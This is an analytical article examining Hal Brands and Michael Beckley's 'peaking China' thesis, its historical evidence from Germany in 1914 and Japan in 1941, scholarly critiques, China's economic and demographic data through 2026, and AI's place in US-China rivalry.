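# Brands and Beckley's peaking China thesis and its use to argue for urgency in the AI race

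## What Danger Zone argues

In *Danger Zone: The Coming Conflict with China* (2022), the American scholars Hal Brands and Michael Beckley set out the peaking China thesis. They argue that a state is most likely to risk using force after a long, fast rise has slowed sharply, while it is still strong enough to act but its leaders have begun to fear the future. They call such a state a peaking power, say that China became one, and conclude that the worst years of the rivalry between China and the United States will come in the 2020s. Writers on the race between the two countries in artificial intelligence (AI) have since used the idea, some citing Brands and Beckley and others reasoning similarly.

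Brands is a historian at Johns Hopkins University who worked on strategic planning for the US secretary of defense in 2015 and 2016, as Crane (2022) notes in an interview with him, *Hal Brands On Navigating America's "Danger Zone" With China*. Beckley is a political scientist at Tufts University who argued in an earlier book, *Unrivaled* (2018), that the United States would remain the world's only superpower. He never expected China to win a long-term competition with the United States, which may help explain why *Danger Zone* focuses on the near term.

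Brands and Beckley published several versions of the argument before the book. *Foreign Affairs* ran an early one, *Competition With China Could Be Short and Sharp*, in December 2020, and a longer report, *Into the danger zone*, followed for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Brands and Beckley (2021) gave the clearest short statement of the thesis in *China Is a Declining Power—and That's the Problem*, a September 2021 *Foreign Policy* article that announced the book. W. W. Norton published *Danger Zone* on 16 August 2022, and Brands and Beckley (2023) added an epilogue for the paperback. Beckley then presented the theory to academics in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), in the journal *International Security*.

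The claim changed a little between 2021 and 2023. The 2021 headline calls China a declining power. By 2023 Beckley distinguished declining powers, which often have to cut their commitments abroad to stay solvent, from peaking ones, whose growth has slowed but not stopped. He had also become more modest about causes. In a passage of the journal article that the John Locke Foundation reproduces, he calls slowing growth "one factor that might compel" a rising state to expand aggressively.

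### Why a rising power should wait

Brands and Beckley argue against power transition theory, which holds that great-power war is most likely when a rising state overtakes the leading one. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, popularised the theory as the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who attributed the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athens and the alarm this caused in Sparta. Allison calculated that three-quarters of the cases in which a rising power met a declining one ended in war. The think tank Defense Priorities (2022) reports both this figure and the objection that Athens was not growing.

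Brands and Beckley accept part of the theory. They write that a poor, weak China would not be a rival to the United States, and that new powers always unsettle old ones. But they disagree with the theory about timing. A state whose position improves every year has good reason to put off a showdown, since it will fight on better terms later. Deng Xiaoping, the leader who opened China's economy, likewise advised his country to hide its capabilities and bide its time. If the state's growth stalls, or its neighbours band together against it, or both, each year of waiting weakens its position, and its leaders may decide to grab what they can. Brands and Beckley argue that the most dangerous path for a state is "a long rise followed by the prospect of a sharp decline".

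This is the logic of preventive war, a war that a state begins now because it expects to be weaker later. In the familiar version, the established power strikes first to stop a challenger from catching up. In Brands and Beckley's version, the challenger strikes first because it expects to decline. Power transition theory implies that a Chinese slowdown should make everyone safer, because it delays the point at which China overtakes the United States, whereas the peaking-power view implies that a slowdown reduces the long-run danger but increases it over the next ten years.

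In the 2021 article, a country can peak through an economic slump or encirclement by rivals, and the two do not always occur together. Germany in 1914, Brands and Beckley's most famous example, is mostly a case of encirclement, while Japan had suffered both by 1941. Beckley's later work emphasizes economic growth. The abstract of his 2023 article mentions American imperialism in the late nineteenth century, the outbreak of the Second World War and Russia's aggression against Ukraine in 2014, but not the First World War.

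### From slowdown to expansion

Beckley gives the causal chain in most detail in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, a 2022 paper for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. The chain starts with rapid growth, which gives a country the means to act abroad and enlarges its ambitions. Its citizens come to expect more each year, and its rivals grow alarmed. These effects persist after the growth ends.

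A long slump follows. Leaders who had won support with rising incomes have less to give the public and the patronage networks that keep them in office. Foreign rivals see a chance to press their advantage. The leaders fear unrest at home and a loss of standing abroad, and they look for a way to restart growth or, failing that, another source of security.

Beckley grants that a slowing power could reform instead of expanding. It could spend more on education and research, or give households better health care and pensions so that they save less and buy more. But such reforms are expensive, usually require higher taxes and can take years to produce results. In *The Dangers of Peak China* (2023), a summary of his journal article for the website Lawfare, he adds that they may mean taking income from the governing elite. Expansion looks easier. It promises new markets and raw materials, rallies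 the nation around the regime and keeps rivals at a distance. It is usually mercantilist, meaning that the state uses money, trade barriers and force to secure markets and resources abroad. Governments lend to firms that go overseas, then build navies to protect what those firms have acquired, and the navies bring them into friction with other great powers.

Beckley defines a peaking power as a great power that grew by at least 3.5 percent a year for a decade or more and whose average growth then fell by at least half over the following decade. He finds nearly a dozen cases in the past 150 years. He says that none of these states quietly accepted slower growth and that all of them expanded abroad, though in different ways.

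The finding sounds stronger than it is because "expansion" covers a great deal. It includes both Nazi Germany and Japan after its boom ended in the 1970s, when Japan bought up foreign companies and began patrolling sea lanes up to 1,000 miles from its coast. We can infer little about the chance of war from such a broad category by itself. The economics writer Noah Smith, who admired the book, made a related complaint in Noahpinion's *Book Review*. He distrusts theories of history and wanted someone with good data on past conflicts to check whether countries start wars at their peak.

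### Closed markets and state-run economies

Beckley uses two conditions to distinguish the violent cases from the rest. One is the openness of the world economy. A slowing power that can sell abroad and trust its shipping routes may recover through trade, while one that faces tariffs and insecure supplies may try to seize what it cannot buy. Japan, for example, chose conquest in the 1930s, when markets were closing, but relied on trade and investment in the 1970s, when they were open.

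The other condition is the state's hold on the economy. When a government has a stake in the survival of large firms and those firms influence it, their failure threatens the regime, so the government tends to shield them at home and find them customers abroad. In the 2023 version, Beckley ties this more closely to autocracy. An autocrat can give the profits of expansion to a small elite and put the burden on everyone else through taxes, tariffs and conscription. Elections make this harder. In the late nineteenth-century United States, Republicans favoured mercantilist expansion, but Democrats cut tariffs and naval construction whenever they held power.

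According to Beckley, every state-dominated economy that faced closing markets during a slowdown turned to military coercion or conquest. His cases are Imperial Russia, Imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and present-day Russia. Five cases is a small sample, and both Japan's political system and its trading environment had changed by the 1970s, so comparing that period with Imperial Japan does not establish which change kept the peace.

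Brands and Beckley think China has peaked because its economy is slowing, its population is ageing, its resources are scarce, its leader Xi Jinping has concentrated power in his own hands and its neighbours are uniting against it. Brands told Crane that they do not predict the fall of the Communist Party, whose future he regards as probably unknowable. They also do not expect China to rampage across Asia as Japan did. China is a high-risk case under Beckley's two conditions, though not a perfect match. It is an authoritarian state with heavy government involvement in business, but he concedes that the world economy is still more open than in earlier periods, even as protectionism grows. How far markets close to China depends partly on American policy, which complicates Brands and Beckley's advice.

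In an April 2026 article by Tufts Now (2026), his university's news service, Beckley has since described a world of stagnating powers in which new ones have stopped emerging. This is a little hard to reconcile with the closing window, a period in which a state can still get its way by force but expects to lose that ability. Leaders have a reason to hurry if they think their rivals will pull ahead, but that reason weakens if the rivals are stagnating too, however bad the troubles at home.

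### A sprint with limits

Brands and Beckley base their policy advice on this timing. Brands told Crane that a "danger zone strategy" suits a country in a long competition that must first get through a shorter period of great danger. His model is the late 1940s, when the United States had to build its alliances against the Soviet Union before the West fell apart. He and Beckley want Washington to make an urgent, decade-long effort against China, although much American planning is paced for a longer contest.

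In practice that means using whatever is already available. Brands complained that much of the US defence programme would deliver its benefits in the 2030s, too late for a crisis over Taiwan in 2025 or 2027. *Danger Zone* includes a scenario of a Chinese invasion in 2025, which the Publishers Weekly review describes as a gamble by leaders afraid of decline. No invasion happened that year, but the book's scenario was not a forecast, and the period of danger it describes runs to the end of the decade.

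Danger Zone puts saving Taiwan first. To conquer the island, China must control the sea and air around it, while American forces need only prevent that control. Beckley would therefore crowd the area with missile launchers, armed drones and smart mines, cutting spending on aircraft carriers if necessary to pay for them. He would also subsidise Taiwan's shift to such weapons and enlist Japan, Australia and others, so that China has to plan for a wider war. Brands also favours speed in diplomacy, preferring rough groupings of willing partners now to an Asian NATO later.

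The other priority is to stop China from dominating what its officials call "chokepoints", goods and services that other countries cannot do without, such as computer chips, telecommunications networks and rare earth minerals. Beckley would leave most other things alone, letting Beijing lose money on its Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure and build aircraft carriers that will not matter for decades.

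He also sets limits on the pressure. In the Wilson Center paper he opposes a full technological embargo, comprehensive economic decoupling and covert action to stir up unrest inside China. In the Lawfare piece he warns that the United States could choke China economically and provoke it over Taiwan while failing to deter it militarily, which he calls a recipe for disaster. If, as his theory holds, closed markets push a slowing autocracy towards violence, then an economic bloc that excludes China, which Brands and Beckley also recommend, carries some of the risk they want to reduce. The two recommendations are consistent only if the economic measures stay narrow and the military ones arrive in time.

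Brands answered the charge of provocation by telling Crane that weakness can provoke as much as strength. He said that the founding of NATO and the rearming of West Germany angered Moscow but had to be done. These are good examples for armies and alliances, but they help less with trade, because in Brands and Beckley's own account of 1941, an American oil embargo helped convince Japan's leaders that time was running out.

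Patrick Cunningham, a US Army major who reviewed *Danger Zone* for Air University, lists "spurring domestic Chinese discontent and instability" among its recommendations for deterring or disrupting an invasion of Taiwan. This seems to conflict with *China's Threat to Global Democracy*, an essay Beckley and Brands (2022) adapted from the book, which rules out seeking regime change and calls efforts to destabilise the Communist Party potentially counterproductive and dangerous. Cunningham may have had a wartime measure in mind. But the essay also recommends hacking surveillance systems so that banned news can spread, and publicising the party's abuses and failures, which officials in Beijing could understandably see as attempts at destabilisation. Cunningham also reports that Beckley and Brands want to bait China into blunders, which the essay does recommend.

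### What the authors say about AI

Brands and Beckley treat AI as one of several technologies that decide which country leads an era. Beckley writes that Britain had iron, steam and the telegraph, and the United States had chemicals, electronics and information technology. He names AI, biotechnology, semiconductors and telecommunications among the sectors that China now wants to dominate. In their 2021 article, Brands and Beckley expect Beijing to use AI, quantum computing and 5G networks to build an economic sphere of influence and make other states do what it wants. Beckley's proposals include widening export controls to cover semiconductors, AI chips and computer-controlled machine tools.

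Brands and Beckley's main concern with AI, in the essay adapted from the book, is surveillance. Software can sort the feeds from millions of cameras, pick out faces and voices, and let officials punish people at once by cutting off their credit, schooling or travel. Autocrats once had to choose between paying for repression and paying for development. "Smart city" systems serve both purposes, since the cameras that track dissidents also help fight crime and run the trains. By 2020, Chinese companies were selling and operating surveillance systems in more than eighty countries.

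Beckley and Brands would bar American and allied firms from transferring advanced speech and facial recognition, computer vision and language processing technology to authoritarian governments. They approve of the chip restrictions Washington imposed in October 2022 and call for similar embargoes to weaken the surveillance state. They also suggest a digital bloc of democracies that would exclude China from the free flow of data and products. Together, these measures come close to the full technological embargo that Beckley warns against, and he and Brands do not say at what point restrictions would amount to one.

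Brands and Beckley do not discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, in any of these writings. They also do not describe AI as a prize that one country wins for good. Brands did tell Crane that the years up to 2030 would be China's best chance for big gains in "the fight for technological supremacy". But the Taiwan window is based on a timetable, in which the Pentagon retires ageing ships and aircraft in the late 2020s and new weapons arrive in the 2030s. Brands and Beckley offer nothing comparable to show when or why a window in technology would shut.

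Brands has since edited a volume on AI. According to a reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, he argues there that an advantage in the technology brings stability. Mark Leonard, a contributor, expects AI to become a commodity and the first mover's advantage to vanish, and Brands himself writes in the conclusion that first movers are "eventually overtaken".

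## What the historical cases show

Brands and Beckley base the thesis mainly on two wars, the one Germany helped start in 1914 and the one Japan started against the United States in 1941. They argue that leaders in both countries accepted a war they might well lose because they expected their chances to be worse a few years later. The remarks they quote from German and Japanese generals make this believable, but it is harder to show that slowing growth caused the leaders to fear waiting.

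### Germany in 1914

Germany rose quickly after its unification in 1871. It overtook Britain in iron and steel, built the best army in Europe and a fleet that threatened British control of the sea, and under Kaiser Wilhelm II sought colonies and a sphere of influence across central Europe. In their 2021 article, Brands and Beckley argue that this behaviour led to Germany's encirclement. Britain, France and Russia formed the Triple Entente to contain it, and Britain and France tried to block its access to oil and iron ore. Meanwhile, Russia's economy was growing faster than Germany's, and ethnic conflict was pulling apart Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally.

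The military balance was also shifting against Germany. France was enlarging its army, and Britain had announced that it would build two battleships for every German one. Russia was adding 470,000 men to its forces and cutting the time it needed to mobilise. Germany was still the strongest military power in Europe in 1914, but by 1916 or 1917 its enemies would badly outmatch it. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, wanted to "defeat the enemy while we still stand a chance of victory", even if Germany had to provoke the war. After Serbian nationalists killed the heir to the Austrian throne in June 1914, Germany urged Austria-Hungary to crush Serbia, although this meant war with Russia and France. Germany then invaded neutral Belgium, even though Moltke expected Britain to join the war.

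In this account, Germany loses ground economically relative to Russia, but Brands and Beckley cite no fall in Germany's own growth rate. Germany before 1914 is also not among the countries that Beckley names as meeting his growth test, which is a decade of fast growth followed by a decade at half that pace or less. Their reading of ancient Athens is similar. Citing the historian Donald Kagan, they write that Athens became more belligerent because it feared a shift in the balance of naval power.

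Jack Levy, a political scientist at Rutgers University, describes the German fear more exactly in *Preventive War*. He defines preventive war narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. He writes that German commanders were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together. Beckley's later work describes a different mechanism, in which a regime seeks new markets because growth has slowed. Faster growth at home would not have reassured Moltke unless it had also produced enough soldiers to match Russia's.

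The German case also fits power transition theory, which Brands and Beckley reject. Germany was a challenger to Britain whose rise had run into obstacles, but it was also Europe's leading land power, and Russia, its larger neighbour, was catching up. Power transition theorists would expect trouble there too. Levy, citing the historian Fritz Fischer, writes that German leaders wanted war to block Russia's rise, but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. The two theories' predictions hardly differ for 1914. Daniel Drezner, a colleague of Beckley's at Tufts who liked *Danger Zone*, complained that the book never explains how its predictions differ from those of power transition theory.

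Other scholars explain the German decision partly by military doctrine. Stephen Van Evera (1984) points to a faith in attack that was common among German officers. Moltke endorsed the principle that the offensive is the best defence, and August von Keim, who founded the nationalist Army League, thought the offensive was the only sure way to win. This faith could have reinforced the fear of decline, since a general who believes that attack is easy has more to fear from a neighbour's growing army and more to gain by moving early. But a more defensively minded general staff might have responded to the same shift in the military balance by strengthening its defences and waiting.

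*What if China is not rising, making it more dangerous?* (2022), a review in Responsible Statecraft, argues more broadly that Brands and Beckley took the most convenient of many explanations for 1914 and 1941 and treated it as fact. The reviewer had taught a college course on the politics of the world wars for many years. His complaint is a fair criticism of how confidently Brands and Beckley write, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because he doesn't say which explanation he would choose instead.

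### Japan in 1941

Japan easily meets the growth test. Its annual economic growth fell by about 70 percent, from 6.1 percent between 1904 and 1919 to 1.8 percent in the 1920s. The Great Depression then closed its export markets. Unemployment soared, and bankrupt farmers sold their daughters. The Soviet Union and Chiang Kai-shek's nationalist movement were challenging Japanese influence in China. From the late 1920s, the Japanese military gradually took over the government. It seized Manchuria in 1931, invaded the rest of China in 1937 and made plans to take the resource-rich colonies of Southeast Asia.

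Japan wanted an empire that could supply itself, but its expansion made it more enemies. The advance into China led to fighting with the Soviet Union, and the plans for Southeast Asia alarmed Britain. The United States, which sold Japan nearly all its oil, was building a military that Japan could not match. In July 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt imposed an oil embargo, which writers on AI have since compared with American controls on chips. Japan had rearmed early and still had a temporary advantage in the Pacific, so it attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor and seized the Philippines, the Dutch East Indies and other territories. General Hideki Tojo acknowledged that victory was unlikely, but thought Japan had to "close one's eyes and jump".

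The timing of Japan's turn to conquest complicates the link between slow growth and war. Brands and Beckley themselves write that Japan cooperated with Britain and the United States on security in Asia through the 1920s, even though its growth collapsed in that decade. It turned to conquest once the Depression had shut its markets. Dale Copeland, a political scientist who wrote on Japan in the same journal issue as Levy, gives trade the larger role. He argues that restrictive trade policies threatened to cut Japan off from resources it badly needed, so its leaders expected economic and military decline and chose war as the lesser of two evils.

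Beckley cites Copeland's work on the period and makes closed markets one of the conditions for a violent response, so their views are fairly close. They would differ most over a country whose growth is slowing but whose supplies are safe. Beckley expects such a country to expand in some form, but it would lack the fear that Copeland describes.

Japan's slowdown had begun about twenty years before Pearl Harbor, and the embargo less than six months before. The slowdown may still have been a distant cause, if it helped bring on the expansion that Roosevelt was responding to, but the embargo set the deadline. Brands and Beckley allow for this by saying that a country can peak because rivals encircle it. But in both of their main cases the encirclement was late and severe, so we cannot tell from them what a slowdown would have done by itself.

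Levy notes that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones that are pulling further ahead, because they would probably lose now as well as later. He calls Japan in 1941 an important exception, and connects it with psychological research that finds people take larger risks to avoid losses than to make gains. That tendency may well explain Tojo's decision, but the fact that Japan was an exception is a reason for caution in using it to predict what other slowing powers will do.

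### Beckley's wider comparison

In his 2022 Wilson Center paper, Beckley looks beyond the two famous wars and finds nearly a dozen great powers that meet his growth test, eight of which he names. The table below lists what each of the eight did abroad and whether a war between great powers followed.

| Power and period of slowdown | Conduct abroad | Great-power war? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, late nineteenth century | Raised tariffs, built a large navy, annexed territory, fought Spain | No |
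| Russia, around 1900 | Built the Trans-Siberian railway, sent 170,000 troops into Manchuria and Korea | Yes, with Japan |
| Japan, between the world wars | Conquered Manchuria, invaded China, attacked the United States | Yes |
| Germany, between the world wars | Conquered its neighbours for resources and "living space" | Yes |
| Soviet Union | Used military coercion and conquest | No |
| France, from the 1970s | Sent 14,000 troops to former African colonies and intervened a dozen times in two decades | No |
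| Japan, from the 1970s | Quintupled foreign investment, bought advanced aircraft and ships, patrolled distant sea lanes | No |
| Russia, after 2009 | Pressed neighbours to join a trade bloc, annexed Crimea | No |

Three of the eight slowdowns ended in a great-power war. Two of those, in Germany and Japan, belong to the same world depression and the same world war, so they are not really independent evidence. The third, in Russia, ended in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, which Japan began. According to Levy, Tokyo feared the completion of the Trans-Siberian railway, the growth of Russia's Far Eastern fleet and the fortification of Port Arthur, Russia's naval base in Manchuria. Japan therefore launched a preventive attack on a state whose economy had stalled because it feared that state's growing strength. Brands and Beckley reasonably say that Russia antagonised Japan by expanding, but Russia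 did not choose war out of fear that its own opportunity was closing.

The mild cases are a problem only for a strong version of the thesis. In passages of his 2023 journal article quoted in Drezner's *The Rising Dangers of a Falling China*, Beckley writes that most attempts to build economic empires fuelled great-power competition and that some triggered major wars. The claim about wars is accurate. His claim that no peaking power quietly accepted slower growth is bolder but harder to test, because he counts so much as expansion that it would be hard to find a great power that did none of it in any twenty-year period.

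A more serious gap is that Beckley selects countries because they slowed down. To know whether slowing makes a great power more dangerous, we would also need to know how often great powers did the same things while still growing fast, and they did them fairly often. Japan won two major wars and gained Taiwan and a foothold in Korea during its long rise. In his Tufts Now interview, Beckley himself called Britain's opium wars against China a canonical case of the conflict that came with the rise of powers able to fight around the world. *Beyond Theoretical Determinism* (2020), a review of several books on power transitions, cites the early United States, which expanded under James Monroe and his predecessors, and Prussia, which occupied Schleswig-Holstein in 1864.

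Beckley also compares some countries with their own earlier behaviour, which is better evidence because it holds geography and much else constant. In the Lawfare piece, he notes that Russia had used trade and investment to extend its influence in the Far East, a policy of "peaceful penetration", and turned to military occupation when its boom ended. Such comparisons depend on getting the order of events right, however, and one example in the 2021 article has the order wrong. Brands and Beckley write that Vladimir Putin invaded two neighbouring countries while facing a severe slowdown after 2008. Russia invaded the first, Georgia, in August 2008, and Beckley's 2022 paper dates the slump to the fall in oil prices in 2009.

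Because Beckley's set has no rising powers that kept rising, it also can't show whether a slowdown raises or lowers the overall risk of war. Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argues that if China falls behind economically, it cannot overtake the United States, so the danger of a power transition war recedes. Drezner thinks Gartzke and Beckley can both be right, since a slowdown may reduce one danger while increasing another. He adds that relations are least stable when all the leading powers are pessimistic, which would make American expectations matter as well as Chinese ones.

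### Powers that cut back instead

Research on declining powers suggests a more peaceful pattern. In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) examined eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power fell at least one place in the ranking of world economic output and stayed there for at least five years. They found that these states usually retrenched, meaning they cut their commitments abroad. The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a short summary of the study, reports that eleven to fifteen of the eighteen did so. War broke out near the change in rank in one to four cases.

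The declining powers were 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Over five years their armed forces shrank by 0.8 percent, while those of other great powers grew by 2.1 percent. Their military spending rose by 2.2 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for the other great powers. Six of the fifteen states that retrenched regained their former rank. None of the others did, but by that count there were only three.

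MacDonald and Parent also found that the faster a state declined, the more it cut back. If fear of a steep fall drives states to gamble, we might have expected the opposite. Beckley answers by distinguishing declining powers from peaking ones. In his account, peaking powers still have the ambitions and weapons of their boom years and believe they can restore their rise if they act soon.

The distinction is sensible, and the two sets of findings are compatible because they measure different things. A country's growth rate can halve without changing its place in the world ranking, and a country that is growing steadily can still lose its place if another grows faster. But the categories overlap in practice. In their later book, *Twilight of the Titans*, MacDonald and Parent treat Russia in 1903 as a declining power, while Beckley treats it as a peaking power that was expanding at almost the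 same time. Leaders have to tell the categories apart without hindsight. A slowdown looks much the same at first whether it is a pause, a peak or the start of a long decline, and how leaders respond probably depends on which they believe it is.

The retrenchment findings also have weaknesses. According to *Beyond Theoretical Determinism*, almost none of the declining powers in MacDonald and Parent's book faced an immediate threat to their survival when they cut back, and "war weariness" describes their condition better. The exception is Britain in 1908, which faced rising German naval power. Britain had launched its first Dreadnought, a new type of battleship, in 1906 and raised its naval budget every year until the First World War, so the reviewer argues that it should not count as a retrenching state. If that is right, the study is mainly evidence that fairly secure countries can decline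 peacefully, and is less informative about a government that feels surrounded, the situation that worries Brands and Beckley.

MacDonald and Parent also find that states retrench more readily when they have allies who can take over some of the burden. This fits Germany in 1914, whose main ally was in worse condition than it was. Levy similarly expects less pressure for preventive war when a state can find allies, build up its arms or revive its economy. He gives several examples of states that saw an unfavourable shift coming and did not fight. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from acquiring nuclear weapons. He can think of no war for which the preventive motive was a sufficient cause, even where that motive was strong.

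*Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, an earlier article by Levy, suggests four factors to look at instead of a growth rate. Levy ties the strength of the preventive motive to how fast a state expects its military position to worsen, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a later war is, and its chances of victory. Moltke's Germany had reason to worry about the first three and still had some hope of victory. Economic growth affects all four, but slowly and indirectly, and a country's growth can slow without any rival gaining on it militarily.

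The reviewer in *Beyond Theoretical Determinism* points out that MacDonald and Parent's cases come from Europe, where great powers shared land borders and could lose territory quickly. In East Asia the competition is largely naval, which he thinks favours the defender and weakens the case for striking early. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison with Germany in 1914, but a weaker reason to doubt the one with Japan, which crossed the Pacific to attack a stronger navy.

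## Whether China has peaked and how it has behaved

Brands and Beckley argue that China's power relative to the United States has peaked, that its leaders believe this, and that the belief makes them readier to use force. Evidence of a slowdown bears directly only on the first claim. Even if China has peaked, its leaders might not believe it, and leaders who fear decline could still choose to wait.

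### Slower growth

In their 2021 article, Brands and Beckley wrote that China's official growth rate had fallen from 14 percent in 2007 to 6 percent in 2019, and they cited studies that put the true rate closer to 2 percent. Total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 1.3 percent a year between 2008 and 2019. Debt grew eightfold over the same years and passed 300 percent of GDP. They expected China to lose 200 million working-age adults between 2020 and 2050 and to gain as many senior citizens. They wrote that every country that had built up debt or lost productivity at close to this pace had gone on to suffer at least one "lost decade" of almost no growth.

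The population forecast has held up best. *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, reports 7.9 million births in 2025, the fewest since records began in the 1950s and little more than half the 2019 number. The working-age population, which China defines as ages 16 to 59, shrank by 6.6 million to 851 million. At that rate, it would lose about 200 million people in thirty years.

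By official figures, the lost decade has not arrived. China's economy grew by 5 percent in 2025, according to CNN's *China records lowest birth rate ever in 2025*, and by 4.6 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). Growth has more than halved since the late 2000s, so China roughly meets the test that Beckley applies to past powers. But 4.6 percent is still above the 3.5 percent that the test counts as a rapid rise, and Japan's growth between the wars fell much lower than China's has.

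The statistics bureau's fuller figures for the same nine months, published by the state news portal 中国网 (2026) in *国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%*, look worse than the headline growth rate of 4.6 percent. Investment in fixed assets such as buildings and machinery fell by 7.2 percent, and property investment by 20.6 percent. Retail sales of consumer goods rose by only 1.1 percent. Exports rose by 16.4 percent, but imports rose by 22.3 percent, so the trade surplus grew only slightly. It is hard to see from these figures where the growth came from. They don't prove the headline rate false, because the investment series differs from the one used in GDP and because spending on services grew faster than spending on goods, but they lend some support to Brands and Beckley's doubts about official growth.

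Other figures have improved. In October 2025 Beckley noted that Chinese prices had fallen for nine quarters in a row, the longest slump of its kind in any major economy for decades. Consumer prices then rose 0.9 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and industrial profits rose 15.7 percent between January and August. Factory prices were 5 percent higher in September than a year earlier, although factories' costs had risen faster.

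### China compared with the United States

A slowdown matters to the thesis mainly if China loses ground to its rivals. In *Peak China?*, a 2025 chapter for a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, Agee defines a peak as the high point of a state's relative power and concedes that it is much easier to recognise in hindsight. GZERO Media's *Has China's power peaked?* points out in reply to Beckley that writers have announced a Chinese peak every few years for decades and have so far been wrong.

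Beckley (2025) argues in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers* that China is already peaking and that no other country is rising fast enough to upset the balance of power. His main measure is GDP in dollars, which shows what a country can buy on world markets. By that measure, China's economy fell from 70 percent of the US economy's size in 2020 to 64 percent in 2024.

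But China's inflation-adjusted output grew faster than America's in those years, so the drop came from prices and the exchange rate. The yuan has since strengthened, from about 7.2 to the dollar in 2024 to about 6.7 implied by Xinhua's conversion of China's 2026 output into dollars. That change alone would raise the ratio from 64 to almost 69 percent. Because the exchange rate can move the ratio this much in two years, the ratio is weak evidence that China has peaked.

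Beckley's argument about net resources, meaning what a state has left after providing for its people, running its economy and securing its territory, is stronger. He writes that over the past two centuries the side with more net resources won 80 percent of wars and every great-power rivalry. He grants that China makes a third of the world's goods and builds more ships, electric vehicles and batteries than all other countries combined. But it needs two to three times as much capital and four times as much labour as the United States to produce each unit of output, and only a third of its working-age adults have finished high school. A complete break in trade would cost China 14 to 21 percent of GDP, and the United States 4 to 7 percent. Beckley compares China with the Soviet Union, which excelled in steel and space while its wider economy rotted.

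These are good reasons to doubt that China will overtake the United States. They matter less for the next few years, because a country fights a short war with the ships and missiles it already has. Agee reports that in war games by RAND and CSIS, two American research institutes, China could inflict serious losses in a brief, intense war near its borders. The United States has also used up many of its munitions in its 2026 war with Iran. The Nightly's *US-China power struggle*, a reprinted *New York Times* column, concludes that the 2020s have gone China's way in important respects but is more doubtful about China's prospects in the 2040s and 2060s. This fits Brands and Beckley's thesis fairly well, since a peaking power would be strong now and weaker later.

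### China's position in AI

The best AI models are American. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and writes that commentators mostly argue over whether China trails by weeks or by months. China's strength is that dozens of its companies produce competitive models, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan, so if one or two fail, others can take their place. China is also a major force in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

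China is much further behind in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Beckley writes that after Washington restricted chip exports in 2022, the American share of the world's AI compute rose by nearly half and China's fell by half, leaving the United States with a fivefold lead. Chinese factories meet less than a fifth of the country's demand for chips, and China imports almost all of the most advanced ones. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that Washington tightened the restrictions again on 19 November 2026.

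Chinese companies are making some progress with substitutes. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips, so those chips are good enough to train a competitive model. But Beckley's figures suggest that in 2025 China was still a long way from making enough of them. His figures are also a reason not to judge China's position by its models alone. Clever engineering might keep a lag of a few months from growing, or the lag might widen as the American advantage in chips accumulates.

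Agee mentions the hope that automation and AI will make up for China's shrinking workforce. Beckley doubts that AI will rescue any economy soon. He mentions forecasts that it will raise world output by 30 percent a year, but favours what he says is most economists' view, that it will add about one percentage point to annual growth. He argues that the worst labour shortages are in physical and social work such as nursing, and that people have to check AI's output because it makes mistakes. He also cites a McKinsey survey in which about 80 percent of companies using generative AI saw no material effect on their profits.

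The survey describes the tools of 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved greatly since. Beckley's other reason, that economies may take decades to reorganise around a new technology, does not depend on how good any one generation of models is. If he is right, AI will not quickly restore China's growth, and America's lead in AI will not quickly widen the economic gap. AI therefore plays a small part in his account of why China might feel rushed. He does not mention AI in his April 2026 interview with Tufts Now.

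### What Chinese leaders believe

Ryan Hass, a Brookings Institution scholar who worked on China policy in the Obama White House, argues that the thesis can explain China's conduct only if Chinese leaders believe their country is at its peak and feel they must act before the moment passes. In *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet*, published in China Leadership Monitor, he finds no evidence of this in the public record up to mid-2024. In March 2024 Xi told American executives that China had not collapsed as earlier theories predicted, and would not peak because of a theory now. Hass's private conversations with Chinese officials and scholars also left him with the impression that most of them think the East is rising and the West declining.

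Xi's language has become gloomier, though. In 2018 he told Chinese ambassadors that the country was enjoying its best period of development in modern times. By January 2019 he was calling its external environment "complex and harsh", and in March 2023 he accused Western countries of containing, encircling and suppressing China. Hass reads this as frustration, well short of panic. But Brands and Beckley say encirclement frightened Germany and Japan, so the 2023 speech supports their case more than he allows.

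Xi's public confidence is also weak evidence, because he could hardly announce that China was declining even if he thought so. Historians know what Moltke and Tojo feared because their private remarks later came out. Hass's conversations with Chinese officials partly answer this objection, but those officials have reasons to sound confident in front of a visiting American. Ratner (2026), who was the Pentagon's senior official for the region under President Biden, assumes in *The Fault Lines in China's Power* that China's leaders have many serious worries. He may be right, but leaders can have many worries without believing that time is against them.

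Hass finds little change in China's approach to Taiwan, where we would most expect to see urgency. China has treated the island in much the same way in its main planning documents for more than twenty years. Xi's best-known statement on the subject, which ties unification to national rejuvenation, repeats what his two predecessors said. China has stockpiled food and energy, which some Americans take as preparation for war, but it has done so openly for many years and for several other reasons.

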